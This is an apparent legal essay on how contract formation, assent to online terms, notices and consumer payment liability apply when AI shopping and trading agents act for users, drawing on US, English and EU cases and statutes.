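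The error doesn't affect the outcome under the mailbox rule or the CISG, because both compare when the acceptance was sent with when the revocation arrived, and the distributor's clock records both events. The receipt rule compares arrivals at two different places, which are recorded on different clocks. A court that compared the logs without correcting for the error would find that the acceptance arrived at −10 and the revocation at 30, and would enforce a contract that does not exist under the rule.

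An expert would notice that the acceptance seems to have arrived 20 milliseconds before it left, while the revocation seems to have taken 80. If both messages really took equally long, the error follows:

clock error = (80 − (−20)) ÷ 2 = 50 ms

Correcting the supplier's log by 50 milliseconds moves the acceptance's arrival back to 40, which is right. But this correction assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, and they don't always. Without that assumption, the logs prove only that the error was between 20 and 80 milliseconds, so the acceptance arrived between 10 and 70. Because the revocation arrived at 30, the logs don't establish which came first, and the case would probably depend on who had the burden of proof.

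The mailbox rule is awkward here because the distributor keeps both of the decisive records, of when it sent the acceptance and when it received the revocation, and could alter them. The supplier can partly check these records against its own clock, by which the acceptance arrived 40 milliseconds after it sent the revocation. If a message and a reply always take at least 60 milliseconds in total, the acceptance must have left before the revocation arrived. If the gap had been more than 60 milliseconds, the supplier could not have told which happened first.

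### An acceptance sent twice

Software often resends a message if no confirmation comes back. Suppose the wholesale agent waits 100 milliseconds, then resends its acceptance at 110 milliseconds, and the copy arrives at 140.

If the network lost the original acceptance, the mailbox rule still produces a contract at 10 milliseconds, for the same reason that Grant had to pay for the shares. Under the receipt rule there is no contract, because the revocation arrived long before the second copy of the acceptance. The CISG is less clear. Read literally, article 16 blocks the revocation because the agent had already dispatched an acceptance. The second copy would then complete the contract at 140 milliseconds if the offer was still open. A court might object that an acceptance that never arrived should not block a revocation.

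Revocation aside, a different problem arises if the original acceptance arrived and only the confirmation was lost. The supplier then has two acceptances. If it offered one lot of 500 boxes, nothing is left to accept the second time, but if it offered as many lots as the distributor wanted, the second acceptance looks like an order for another 500. A clerk who got the same telex twice in a minute would have asked about it, but at ten orders a second, identical orders 100 milliseconds apart may be normal.

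Programmers solve this by giving each order a unique number and repeating it on every retry, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. The number also helps in court, because a reasonable supplier that sees the same order number twice will understand the second message as a repeat. Without the number, the distributor may have to rely on the law of mistake.

### How long an offer stays open

An unrevoked offer still lapses eventually. If it has no deadline, the other side has a reasonable time to accept. Article 18 of the CISG requires courts to consider the circumstances, including how fast the offeror's means of communication was. This rule suits a private seller who e-mails the household agent about a second-hand kettle and would hardly expect an answer within a second.

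If the price of paper changes every second, an offer that stays open for ten seconds lets the wholesale agent profit without risk by waiting, then accepting if the price rises and letting the offer lapse if it falls. A reasonable time should therefore be shorter than the time in which prices usually move by an amount that matters. This standard is sensible but nearly useless to the parties, because their programs must determine whether three seconds is too long before they send a message, and a judge would settle that question only years later.

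An offer can state when it expires, and this is an old practice. The telex that opened the negotiations in *Entores* asked for a reply before 4 p.m., and the iron in *Stevenson v McLean* was on offer until Monday. At machine speed, the wording needs more care. If an offer is "valid for 200 milliseconds", the period could start when the offer is sent or when it arrives, and a transit time of 30 milliseconds is 15% of that period. For simultaneous electronic communication, the CISG Advisory Council starts the period when the offer reaches the other side. A fixed time of day avoids that question, but the parties' clocks may disagree.

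The parties can remove both doubts by agreeing, in one sentence, that an acceptance counts only if it reaches the offeror's server by a stated time on the offeror's clock. The accepting party has to trust that clock, so it will want confirmation of the recorded time.

Under the CISG, fixing a period for acceptance can make an offer irrevocable until the period ends, whereas in English law a bare promise to keep an offer open isn't binding. This matters little if the period is two seconds, but a supplier that sets an hour may regret being bound for that long. The greater risk comes from Article 21, under which a late written acceptance still takes effect if it shows that it would have arrived on time in normal transmission, unless the offeror objects without delay. A time stamp in the message could show this. A supplier whose system discards late acceptances without replying may therefore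 have contracts it doesn't know about. An automatic reply that the offer has lapsed would prevent this.

Suppliers can also avoid making offers, since article 11 of the 2005 convention treats open online prices as invitations to make offers, much as English and German law do. UNCITRAL considered treating interactive ordering systems as offers, partly because buyers of goods with volatile prices might rely on them, but decided against it. If the price feed is only an invitation, the agent's order is the offer, and the supplier can reject it when the price has moved. This reverses the roles in the timestamp example, so the distributor is the one trying to revoke before the supplier's confirmation takes effect.

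### Whether the mailbox rule is obsolete

Judges and scholars have said since at least 1955 that the mailbox rule is unnecessary for fast messages. In *Entores v Miles Far East Corp*, as extracted by Australian Contract Law, Lord Justice Parker treats it as a rule of convenience that instantaneous communication makes unnecessary. Rawls calls for abolishing the rule even for letters.

They are right about the rule's original purpose. The wholesale agent can learn in 60 milliseconds whether its acceptance arrived, and it has no reason to book a lorry before then. But the time between orders has shrunk along with the delivery time, so the average number of acceptances in transit has fallen only by about half. A merchant who posted one acceptance a week, each taking four days to arrive, had on average 0.57 acceptances in the post. The wholesale agent, sending ten a second that take 30 milliseconds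 each, has on average 0.3 on the network.

Suppose also that every supplier replaces its offer once a second, and that the agent's acceptances are spread evenly over time. The mailbox and receipt rules disagree whenever an acceptance leaves during the last 30 milliseconds before a revocation arrives. That is 3 per cent of acceptances:

10 acceptances per second × 0.03 × 3,600 seconds = 1,080 disputed contracts an hour

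If each of these contracts is worth two euros to one side, the choice of rule shifts 2,160 euros an hour between the parties. No one would go to court over just one of them. Regular trading partners would settle the matter in advance, as securities exchanges do with their own rules and sometimes with deliberate delays.

The CISG's solution is the best default for parties that have not agreed on a rule of their own. It avoids the harshest feature of the mailbox rule, which bound offerors to acceptances that never arrived, and it uses a single clock to decide whether the acceptance or the revocation came first. The offeror loses the power to revoke 30 milliseconds earlier than under the receipt rule, but that seems a reasonable trade for a result that someone can prove.

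Proof still depends on somebody keeping the records. Under UETA, an automatic acknowledgement establishes that a message arrived but not that its content arrived unchanged, so a party needs detailed logs to prove the content. Companies often delete these logs after a few weeks to save storage, while English law gives a party six years to sue on an ordinary contract.

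## Agreement to terms that only software has read

The parties may agree on when they made a contract but disagree about what is in it. Suppose the household agent orders a coffee machine from an American shop whose conditions run to forty pages. One clause sends every dispute to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and another stops customers from suing as a group. The order counts as the user's own, but ordinary contract law decides whether those conditions are part of the contract.

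### Assent as outward conduct

Under the objective theory of assent, people have agreed to a term if their words and conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to think so. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine that soon jammed. A clause in small print, which she hadn't read, took away the warranties she would otherwise have had. The court held her to it because she had signed.

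The theory stops buyers from escaping a bad clause by not reading it, but it doesn't protect a seller who misled the buyer about the terms.

Most buyers sign nothing, so courts ask whether the seller gave reasonable notice of the terms in time. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine, and the ticket referred to conditions posted inside the car park. The Court of Appeal held that the conditions came too late, because the driver had already made the contract and could not negotiate with the machine. English law takes the same approach online. In *Artificial Acceptance*, the law firm Cripps explains that sellers must give buyers a fair chance to see the terms, and asks whether buyers have had that chance when only an AI system has seen them.

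### How US courts apply the theory to websites

American courts hold website users to terms they actually knew about. They also hold users to terms they never saw if the site put them on inquiry notice and they then did something that clearly signalled agreement. Most of the cases concern arbitration clauses, because a company that wants to keep a customer out of court must first show that the customer agreed to arbitrate.

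In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users downloaded a free program by clicking a button. The page mentioned a licence only below the button, out of view until users scrolled down. A federal appeals court held that a reasonably prudent internet user would not have known about the licence, so users did not accept it by clicking "Download". In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court enforced terms that a passenger had never opened. The sign-up screen fitted on a phone without scrolling, and a line under the button said that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms, with a blue link to them.

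Under *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the consumer must take some action that "unambiguously manifests" assent to them. The two sites in that case failed both requirements because they printed the notice in tiny grey type and did not tell users that clicking "continue" would count as agreement.

Lawyers sort websites by how they ask for agreement. With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks "I agree". With browsewrap, the site has a link to its terms somewhere and treats any use of the site as acceptance. In between is the sign-in wrap, where a notice says that clicking a button with another purpose, such as "Purchase", also accepts the terms. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares three recent decisions that show how much depends on the layout:

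- In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a video subscriber was not bound. Small grey text sat beneath two large red buttons, among other notices about age limits and renewal.
- In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, a man who clicked "Calculate" on a mortgage site was bound. The notice was directly below the button, the link was blue, and the site was one where people expect terms. The court still called the question of conspicuousness close.
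- In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, users of a finance app were not bound by clicking "Continue" on a screen from 2019. Two of them were bound by clicking "I agree" on a screen from 2025.

The wording matters as much as the layout. According to ArentFox Schiff's *No Assent, No Agreement* (2025), a court refused to treat a click on "Pay Now" as agreement because nothing on the page linked paying to the terms. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that xAI's terms for its chatbot, Grok, did not bind a user. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls that result easily avoidable.

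### How few people open the terms

The test is what a reasonable person would notice, but people hardly ever read the terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did left too soon to read more than a small part of it. The researchers recorded actual browsing, so the results don't depend on people's own accounts of what they read, though software shoppers may not be typical of everyone.

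In an earlier study of 47,399 households visiting 81 software retailers, Marotta-Wurgler found that contracts that were easier to find did not attract significantly more readers. The few people who did read a contract were no less likely to buy when its terms were one-sided.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested directly whether people read terms of service by asking 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent of the students missed this and a clause about passing data to the US National Security Agency and employers. Students who expect nothing to come of a sign-up may read less than people spending money, but the browsing data suggest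 that the difference is small.

An AI agent replaces a person who would have clicked to accept within a minute, without reading the terms carefully, and courts have held such people to the terms for decades.

### When an agent clicks the button

The household agent can reach the shop's page and click a button under a notice like Uber's. The attribution rules treat the click as the user's own, but that doesn't settle whether the user has agreed to everything. The test for agreement has several parts, and not every part applies in the same way when software clicks.

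Courts look at font size, colour, clutter and distance from the button because these affect what a reasonably prudent internet user, a person with ordinary eyesight and limited patience, would see. An agent that reads a page's code reads the grey text in *Tejon* as easily as the red buttons. One that works from screenshots may miss it, as a person would. If courts asked what a reasonable agent would notice, almost any link would be conspicuous, and sellers could stop making their terms easy for people to see.

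Courts should therefore judge the page by the standard they apply to human visitors, even if software visited it. The shop designed the page for people and usually can't tell in advance whether a visitor will be a person or software. This gives the user no unfair advantage, since a customer who used the page themselves would have had the same defence.

Actual notice is a harder question when only software has read the terms. A person who reads hidden terms can't complain that they were hidden. If the agent downloads and processes all forty pages, a shop with a record of the download will argue that the user knew the terms. Agency law would support the shop if the software were a legal agent, because it generally treats what a legal agent learns on the job as known to the principal. But an AI agent is not a legal agent, and the user arguably doesn't know terms that only software has processed.

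If an agent's knowledge counts as its user's, the law could penalise people for using careful agents. Suppose two agents buy from a shop that puts its terms, including an arbitration clause, behind a link that is hard to find. The clause would bind the user whose agent read the terms but not the user whose agent ignored the link. An agent's knowledge of a term should count against its user only when the agent has passed the term on, or when the user has told it which terms to accept.

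Older cases about automated visitors support enforcing the terms, but they involve businesses. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio ran a program that queried a database of website owners every day to find sales leads. Each reply came with terms that restricted marketing. Verio had never clicked "I agree", but it admitted that it knew the terms, and the court held that it accepted them by continuing to send queries. A year later, in *Cairo v. Crossmedia Services*, a federal trial court in California went further, reasoning that repeated automated visits could themselves justify treating a company as if it knew a site's terms. A firm that builds such a program can be expected to have someone look at the sites it visits, but the household agent's user didn't choose the shop and may visit it only once.

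The act of agreement is also a problem, because agents click many things just to get past a page. In *Alba v. Harbor Freight*, a retailer's cookie banner treated any response as acceptance of its terms, including clicking "Reject All Cookies" or continuing to browse. *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*, on Eric Goldman's blog, doubts that someone who opens the cookie settings wants to make a contract. An agent that dismisses a banner to see a price shows even less intent to make one.

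The 2025 screen in *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026) poses a greater risk. Everyone who wanted to keep using the app had to get past it, according to the order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Two plaintiffs clicked "I agree" after their lawsuit had begun, and the court applied the new arbitration clause to the existing dispute. An agent that manages its user's accounts could click through the same screen in a second and take the user's pending case out of court.

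A court may enforce terms against a user whom someone else deceived. In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (February 2026), described in Proskauer's *Beyond the Screen* (2026), the victim of a cryptocurrency scam had accepted terms at a bitcoin machine before paying, and the court sent the claim against the machine's operator to arbitration. If a stranger's hidden instructions lead the household agent to a shop's checkout, the shop will similarly argue that the terms accepted there bind the user.

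### When there is no page

The wholesale agent sends orders through programming interfaces, where a link has no colour or other visual appearance to judge. Some interfaces do include references to terms. The Legal Context Protocol's documentation shows that the checkout response in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, one of the shared standards for agent purchases, can include a link labelled as the terms of use. The link is one line of data among many. Since conspicuousness has no meaning here, the useful question is whether the receiving program was built to look for the link.

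In *Contracting By Agent* (2026), Patel asks which act counts as agreement in such a purchase. It could be the user's original instruction, a standing setting, the agent's request to the interface, or the payment. These acts prove different things. For instance, a payment shows that the card network accepted the transaction, but not that the user agreed to limit the seller's liability. Patel advises companies to choose one act deliberately and save the exact terms in force at the time of purchase.

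Businesses can solve most of this with a framework agreement, which people negotiate and sign once and which then governs every order. Problems remain when the terms change. Suppose the framework refers to conditions at a web address, and the supplier replaces the liability clause there. If nobody at the distributor hears about the change for eight hours, the wholesale agent will place 288,000 orders in that time at ten orders a second.

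In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer didn't have to keep checking a website for new terms, because checking would have been tedious and the customer wouldn't have known when to look. Neither reason helps the distributor much, because a program can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, before each order and compare it with the last one. A court might reasonably expect a firm that trades so fast to do this, but it should also expect the supplier to announce the change, since that takes even less effort.

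Without a framework, each side's system may attach its own conditions. For sales of goods between merchants, section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the main US statute on commercial sales, lets minor extra terms in an acceptance become part of the contract unless the other side objects within a reasonable time. This rule again assumes that someone reads and considers the confirmation. The statute allows the distributor to avoid the problem by stating in every order that it accepts only its own terms.

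The Legal Context Protocol is meant to fill the gap with a common format. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the company Integra Ledger launched it with other firms on 24 June 2026 (Cejvan, 2026, *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*). In the protocol's simplest form, a seller puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The agent fetches the file, follows a link to the terms, reads them, and buys or declines. The protocol's instructions include the statement "Proceeding constitutes consent" and a comparison of this kind of consent to browsewrap and clickwrap.

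That comparison is generous. The fixed address solves browsewrap's worst problem, because an agent always knows where to find the terms. But courts also distrust browsewrap because using a site doesn't clearly signal agreement, and a sentence in a technical standard can't change that for users who have never heard of the standard.

The protocol's stronger selling point is better records. When people make a deal, they leave messages and drafts, and someone can later testify about what they meant. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that agents making millions of transactions may leave partial or conflicting records, or none. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol records what the merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and can stop unfamiliar or expensive purchases until a person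 approves. The association earns fees from arbitrations, so it has an interest in a protocol that would make arbitration clauses easier to prove.

### The nearest court decision

No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's acceptance of terms binds its user. The closest ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected, and in March a trial court temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

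Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute that penalises unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian law. The appeals court lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers.

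The holding is preliminary and covers only the meaning of "access" in those statutes, as applied to this assistant on the evidence so far. The case continues. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service, but they did not consider whether an agent's click accepts such terms. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

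The reasoning still helps a seller a little, because if the user is the visitor, the user is also the obvious person to hold to the terms. Perplexity's assistant took screenshots in a browser on the user's own computer and sent them to Perplexity for instructions, according to *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (2026), on the site Chat GPT Is Eating the World. But OpenAI's Dots run on computers in the cloud, so a court could see the provider as more directly involved.

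Ordering a service for someone else doesn't always bind that person to its terms. A woman ordered an Uber for her husband, who was badly hurt in a crash. Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says* reports that he could sue in court because he had never opened an account or agreed to Uber's terms. The case doesn't release the household agent's user from the terms, because the user set the agent to work, but it would help a guest scalded by the coffee machine.

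### Consent to electronic documents

E-SIGN has a separate consent procedure for consumers. Some laws require a business to give consumers certain information in writing, such as the cost of a loan. Under section 101(c), an electronic document satisfies these laws only if the consumer has agreed to receive it electronically. Before the consumer agrees, the business must explain any right to a paper copy, how to withdraw consent, and what hardware and software the consumer needs. The consumer must then consent electronically in a way that "reasonably demonstrates" that they can open the documents.

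Congress worried more that people would lack a suitable computer or program than that they wouldn't read the documents. Suppose the household agent finances a fridge with a 24-month loan. The lender sends a test file, and the agent opens it and confirms. This shows that the agent can open the file, but the user may not know it exists. If the agent saves the documents where the user can find them, it meets most of the statute's purpose, but the wording refers to the consumer's own ability to open them. A careful lender would ask the user directly, and would need to do so only once because the consent can cover later documents.

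E-SIGN expressly provides that a missing demonstration does not by itself cancel the loan, but the lender could still face penalties under the law that required the written information.

### The European payment button

EU law relies less on assent and more on giving the consumer specific information. Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011) lists about twenty items that an online seller must provide before a sale, from the seller's address to the right to withdraw. Under Article 8(2), the seller must show the most important items clearly and prominently just before the consumer orders. These are the main features of the product, the total price, and how long the contract and any minimum commitment last.

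The seller must also ensure that the consumer, when placing the order, "explicitly acknowledges" a duty to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button or using a "similar function", its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller does not meet these requirements, the consumer is not bound by the order.

The EU's Court of Justice applies the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a man reserved hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button marked "complete booking" in German, but he never arrived, and the hotel wanted 2,240 euros. The court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the price obvious. In *Conny* (2024), the court applied the rule to a service that charged customers only if it won their cases.

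Busch points out that when a browsing agent clicks a correctly labelled order button, it is unresolved whether the consumer has acknowledged the duty to pay. If the agent's acts count as the user's, the user has acknowledged it. But the label is meant to make a person hesitate before spending money, and it can't do that if the user is asleep when the agent clicks. Busch counts this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law and suggests clarifying that an agent can give the acknowledgement.

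The user's earlier permission is a poor substitute under the directive's current text, because the consumer must give the acknowledgement when placing the order and article 25 doesn't let consumers waive their rights. Approval at checkout is safer, but the button's wording also matters. If the AI company's app shows "Approve" and the shop never displays its own button, whether the shop's contracts are binding depends on another firm's label.

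Busch argues that when agents use programming interfaces, compliance with rules designed for screens becomes "structurally impossible", because the agent never encounters a button or a prominent notice. The online withdrawal button has the same problem. *Agentic Commerce is Coming, but Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It* (Clemens, 2026) warns more generally that such rules could hold back useful shopping agents.

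Agents may still be able to comply with the payment rule. The label requirement applies only if the order involves a button or something similar, and a required field in the order message where the agent confirms the duty to pay could arguably count as similar. The duty to display facts prominently is harder to meet, since nothing in a data message is more prominent than anything else. Busch proposes that lawmakers state the aim of each rule and build its requirements into the shared protocols, so that an order without the acknowledgement wouldn't go through. Disclosures could also be longer, because agents can pick out what matters to their users.

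Until someone settles the question, sellers carry the risk. The directive releases only the consumer from the contract, so a user could keep the agent's good purchases and reject the bad ones. For most goods this adds little to the 14-day right to withdraw. It matters more for hotel rooms and concert tickets for fixed dates, which that right doesn't cover.

### Real consent or faster traps

Optimists can point to Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde's 1979 economic argument that sellers would offer fair terms to everyone if enough buyers compared them, because losing those buyers would cost too much. One or two readers in a thousand are far too few. If a tenth of buyers used agents that read every contract, sellers would have a reason to offer fair terms, and people who shopped for themselves might also benefit. Busch likewise expects agents to cope with disclosures that overwhelm people.

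For this to work, the agent must do more than read the terms. It must know what its user wants, but few people have views on arbitration. It must also find a seller with better terms. Finally, it must act in the user's interest, although Busch warns that an agent's provider may have commercial reasons to favour certain sellers.

Even a loyal agent may accept an arbitration clause. Suppose the clause costs the buyer 500 euros in one purchase out of 10,000. The average cost is five cents per purchase, so an agent that finds the same coffee machine ten cents cheaper with the clause should choose that offer. Sellers that use such clauses would keep winning sales, and the clauses would remain just as common even though consent to them would be better informed than before.

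The pessimistic prediction concerns how often agents could accept terms. If the household agent compares 30 shops for each of three purchases a week, it visits 4,680 shop pages a year. Under the cookie banner in *Alba*, each visit could count as acceptance. In Patel's more ordinary example, an agent buys an equivalent replacement product whose terms turn a single purchase into a subscription.

Patel also sees a better defence for users. Courts can refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if both the term and the way the parties made the contract were unfair. Sellers usually answer that the buyer had a chance to read the terms. That answer is weaker when the buyer was never at the checkout. It still carries some weight because the user chose to stay away, and the terms are no harsher because only software read them.

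Both predictions are probably right, but about different clauses. Agents should do well with terms they can convert into money, such as renewal charges, return postage and cancellation fees. They will do less for rights that rarely matter and have no obvious price. European consumers already have some protection for those rights, because the Unfair Contract Terms Directive (1993) lets courts strike out seriously unbalanced terms whether or not anyone read them. American consumers have less, since the Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule against many class-action waivers.

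In 1960, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested how to treat paper forms that buyers signed without reading. In his view, a buyer who signs a standard form really agrees to the few points the parties discussed, and gives only a "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as it is not unreasonable and doesn't undermine the main bargain. This fits the household agent's user well, who wanted a coffee machine within a budget and expected the usual small print. A court could hold the user to that much without claiming that anyone had agreed to a subscription.

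## Notices that start or stop a deadline

A notice is a message between parties to a contract that preserves a right, ends the contract or shifts a loss from one side to the other. A buyer might report that a coffee machine leaks, a supplier might say that it wants to stop supplying, or an account holder might tell the bank about payments on a statement that they don't recognise. Parties have to give most notices within a set or reasonable time.

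### Receiving a notice and knowing what it contains

A notice can take effect before anyone has read it. Section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which the West Virginia Legislature's *Notice; knowledge* gives in full, distinguishes notice from knowledge, which it defines as actual knowledge. A person gives notice by taking steps that would normally inform the other side, even if the other side never learns of it. The other side receives the notice when it comes to their attention, or when it arrives in a reasonable form at the place of business through which they made the contract or at an address they present as the place for such messages.

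A further rule applies to organisations, because a letter may take time to get from the post room to the right person. A notice takes effect for a particular transaction when it comes to the attention of "the individual conducting that transaction". If the organisation was slow to pass it on, the notice takes effect when it would have reached that individual with due diligence. An organisation uses due diligence if it has reasonable routines for passing on important information and generally follows them.

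No individual conducts the wholesale agent's transactions. Suppose a supplier writes to the distributor's general mailbox at nine o'clock to report that a batch of paper is damp, while the agent, which doesn't read that mailbox, keeps ordering from the batch. Read literally, the rule applies to nobody here. The distributor could argue that the notice never took effect, and accepting that argument would reward firms for removing people from their buying.

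A court would do better to ask when reasonable routines would have delivered the message to someone able to stop the orders. If an employee needed ten minutes to read it and pause the agent, the notice took effect at 9:10, after the agent had placed 6,000 more orders. The court might also expect a firm that buys at this speed to have a program monitoring its mailbox, which would cut the delay to seconds.

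### Complaints about defective goods

Under UCC section 2-607(3)(a), a buyer that has accepted goods loses every remedy for a breach unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. Article 39 of the UN sales convention (CISG) is similar, but the notice must specify what is wrong and generally must be given within two years after the buyer receives the goods. Prompt notice lets the seller repair or replace the goods and inspect them while the evidence is fresh. The UCC's official comment allows consumers more time than merchants because the rule is meant to defeat commercial bad faith, not to deprive good-faith consumers of a remedy.

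Machine speed matters less here than one might expect, because paper still travels by lorry and a person has to open the box. But an agent can place many more orders before the first delivery arrives. The wholesale agent places 864,000 orders a day. If 1 per cent go to the supplier with damp paper, and the first delivery takes a day, the agent has placed 8,640 bad orders before anyone at the distributor could have found the defect. The distributor has lost no rights, because its time to complain hasn't started, but it has thousands of orders to send back.

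Automatic measurement can make a deadline start earlier. Section 1-202 equates "discover" with actual knowledge, and it is doubtful whether a sensor reading that no employee has seen counts as knowledge. If the warehouse scales record that every box is 200 grams light, the distributor may not have discovered the shortage, but it probably should have. Its reasonable time would then run from when a sensible firm would have looked at the data.

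Software can also send thousands of complaints, so a cautious distributor might have a program complain about every delivery. Under the UCC, a buyer need say little more than that the transaction is still troublesome, so a blanket complaint could arguably pass, though the seller would learn nothing from it. The CISG filters out such complaints better because it requires detail. In 1989 a Munich court rejected a notice that complained only of poor workmanship and bad fit in a shipment of clothes. An agent could easily give more detail than that by attaching the batch number, a photograph and a moisture reading.

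A notice sent to the seller's complaints address counts as received even if only software handles that address. A seller whose system files 8,640 detailed complaints unread can't object that it had no chance to fix the problems. Under article 27 of the CISG, the seller also bears the risk that a properly sent complaint is lost in transit.

### Ending a contract or changing its terms

UCC section 2-309(3) requires a party that terminates a sales contract to give reasonable notice, unless the contract ends on an agreed event. The official comment explains that the other side needs time to find a substitute. The wholesale agent can find another paper supplier in under a second, but the distributor may have booked lorries and warehouse space around the old supplier's deliveries, so the reasonable period should depend on the slowest arrangement that has to change.

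Courts have long enforced termination notices that nobody had read. In *The Brimnes* (1974), shipowners sent a telex during office hours to withdraw a ship from its charterer, whose staff didn't see the message until the next morning. The English Court of Appeal held that the withdrawal took effect when the telex arrived. This was fair enough for an office that should have had someone at the machine. With AI agents, the greater danger is in sending notices. A faulty agent that sends a termination notice to the distributor's best supplier may end the contract before anyone can retract the notice. Firms can guard against this by agreeing that only a notice signed by a named officer ends the contract, since termination is one of the few messages worth slowing down.

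Changes of terms usually need no reply. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers that they didn't need to do anything, and that the new agreement would apply if they continued to use its online services after 24 November 2026. One of the changes concerned AI agents that access customers' accounts. If a customer left an agent running and it logged in on 25 November to check the balance, that would be use of the service, and the bank could argue that the customer had accepted the new agreement, including the clause about AI agents.

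Payment law gives customers time to react to changes in their terms. Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, requires at least 21 days' notice of changes that raise fees or increase the customer's liability. EU and UK rules generally require two months' notice and let the customer leave free of charge. An agent would make these periods more useful if it read each notice the day it came and told its user in one sentence what had changed. But the rules don't limit how often terms can change, so a bank with good software could revise them every week.

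### Reporting unauthorised payments in the United States

Regulation E ties dollar amounts to deadlines. It protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, and their share of the loss depends on how soon they report the loss or theft of an "access device", such as a debit card or a PIN. The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out three levels:

- A consumer who reports within two business days of learning of the loss or theft bears at most 50 dollars.
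- A consumer who reports later than that bears at most 500 dollars.
- A consumer who fails to report a transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it also bears, without limit, later transfers made between the end of the 60 days and the report.

For the higher amounts, the bank must show that a timely report would have prevented the later transfers. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example. A consumer learns on 1 January that a thief has taken their debit card. The thief takes 100 dollars on 2 January and 600 dollars on 6 January, and the bank sends a statement on 30 January. The thief takes another 400 dollars on 10 April, and the consumer reports the theft the next day. The consumer owes 900 dollars in total, with 500 for the January transfers and all 400 for the April one.

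The deadlines are lenient. According to the *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), receiving a statement doesn't conclusively prove that a consumer knew of a theft. Writing the PIN on the card doesn't raise the consumer's liability, and a hospital stay extends the time to report. A report counts once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no employee receives it, so leaving the inbox to software doesn't help the bank. A written report counts from when it is mailed. Someone else may also report on the consumer's behalf. The comment was written with people in mind, but a report from the consumer's own AI agent would probably count as the consumer's.

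None of this slows the loss itself. Suppose a thief's program uses a stolen debit card to make one 20-dollar purchase a minute for 48 hours. That is 2,880 purchases:

20 dollars × 60 purchases an hour × 48 hours = 57,600 dollars

If the owner reports the theft within two business days, the owner pays 50 dollars and the bank bears 57,550. Two business days can be much longer than 48 hours. In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer learns of a theft at 6 p.m. on Friday and has until 11.59 p.m. on Monday to report it. In those 78 hours, the program could spend 93,600 dollars. Reporting late, but within the 60 days, costs the owner at most another 450 dollars, which the program spends in less than 23 minutes. The deadline gives the owner a reason to call, but the amount the owner could lose barely depends on how fast the program spends.

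The 57,600 dollars is a worst case for an account with no spending limit. Few households keep that much in a current account, and a bank's fraud checks would probably block the card well before the charges reached that sum. A 300-dollar limit would stop the purchases after 15 minutes.

### When the user gave the agent the card

The result may be very different if the household agent makes the same 2,880 purchases by mistake. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the access device, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes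 beyond what the consumer allowed.

If the law treats the household agent as a tool, the user initiated the payments, so they were not unauthorised. If a court regards the AI company as a person to whom the user gave the card, the exclusion for people who were given the card applies. Either way, the user bears the whole 57,600 dollars. It wouldn't help the user to argue that the exclusion can't cover software because software isn't a person, since then no person other than the user initiated the payments. And if the 2,880 phone cases are delivered, the bank will say that the user got a benefit.

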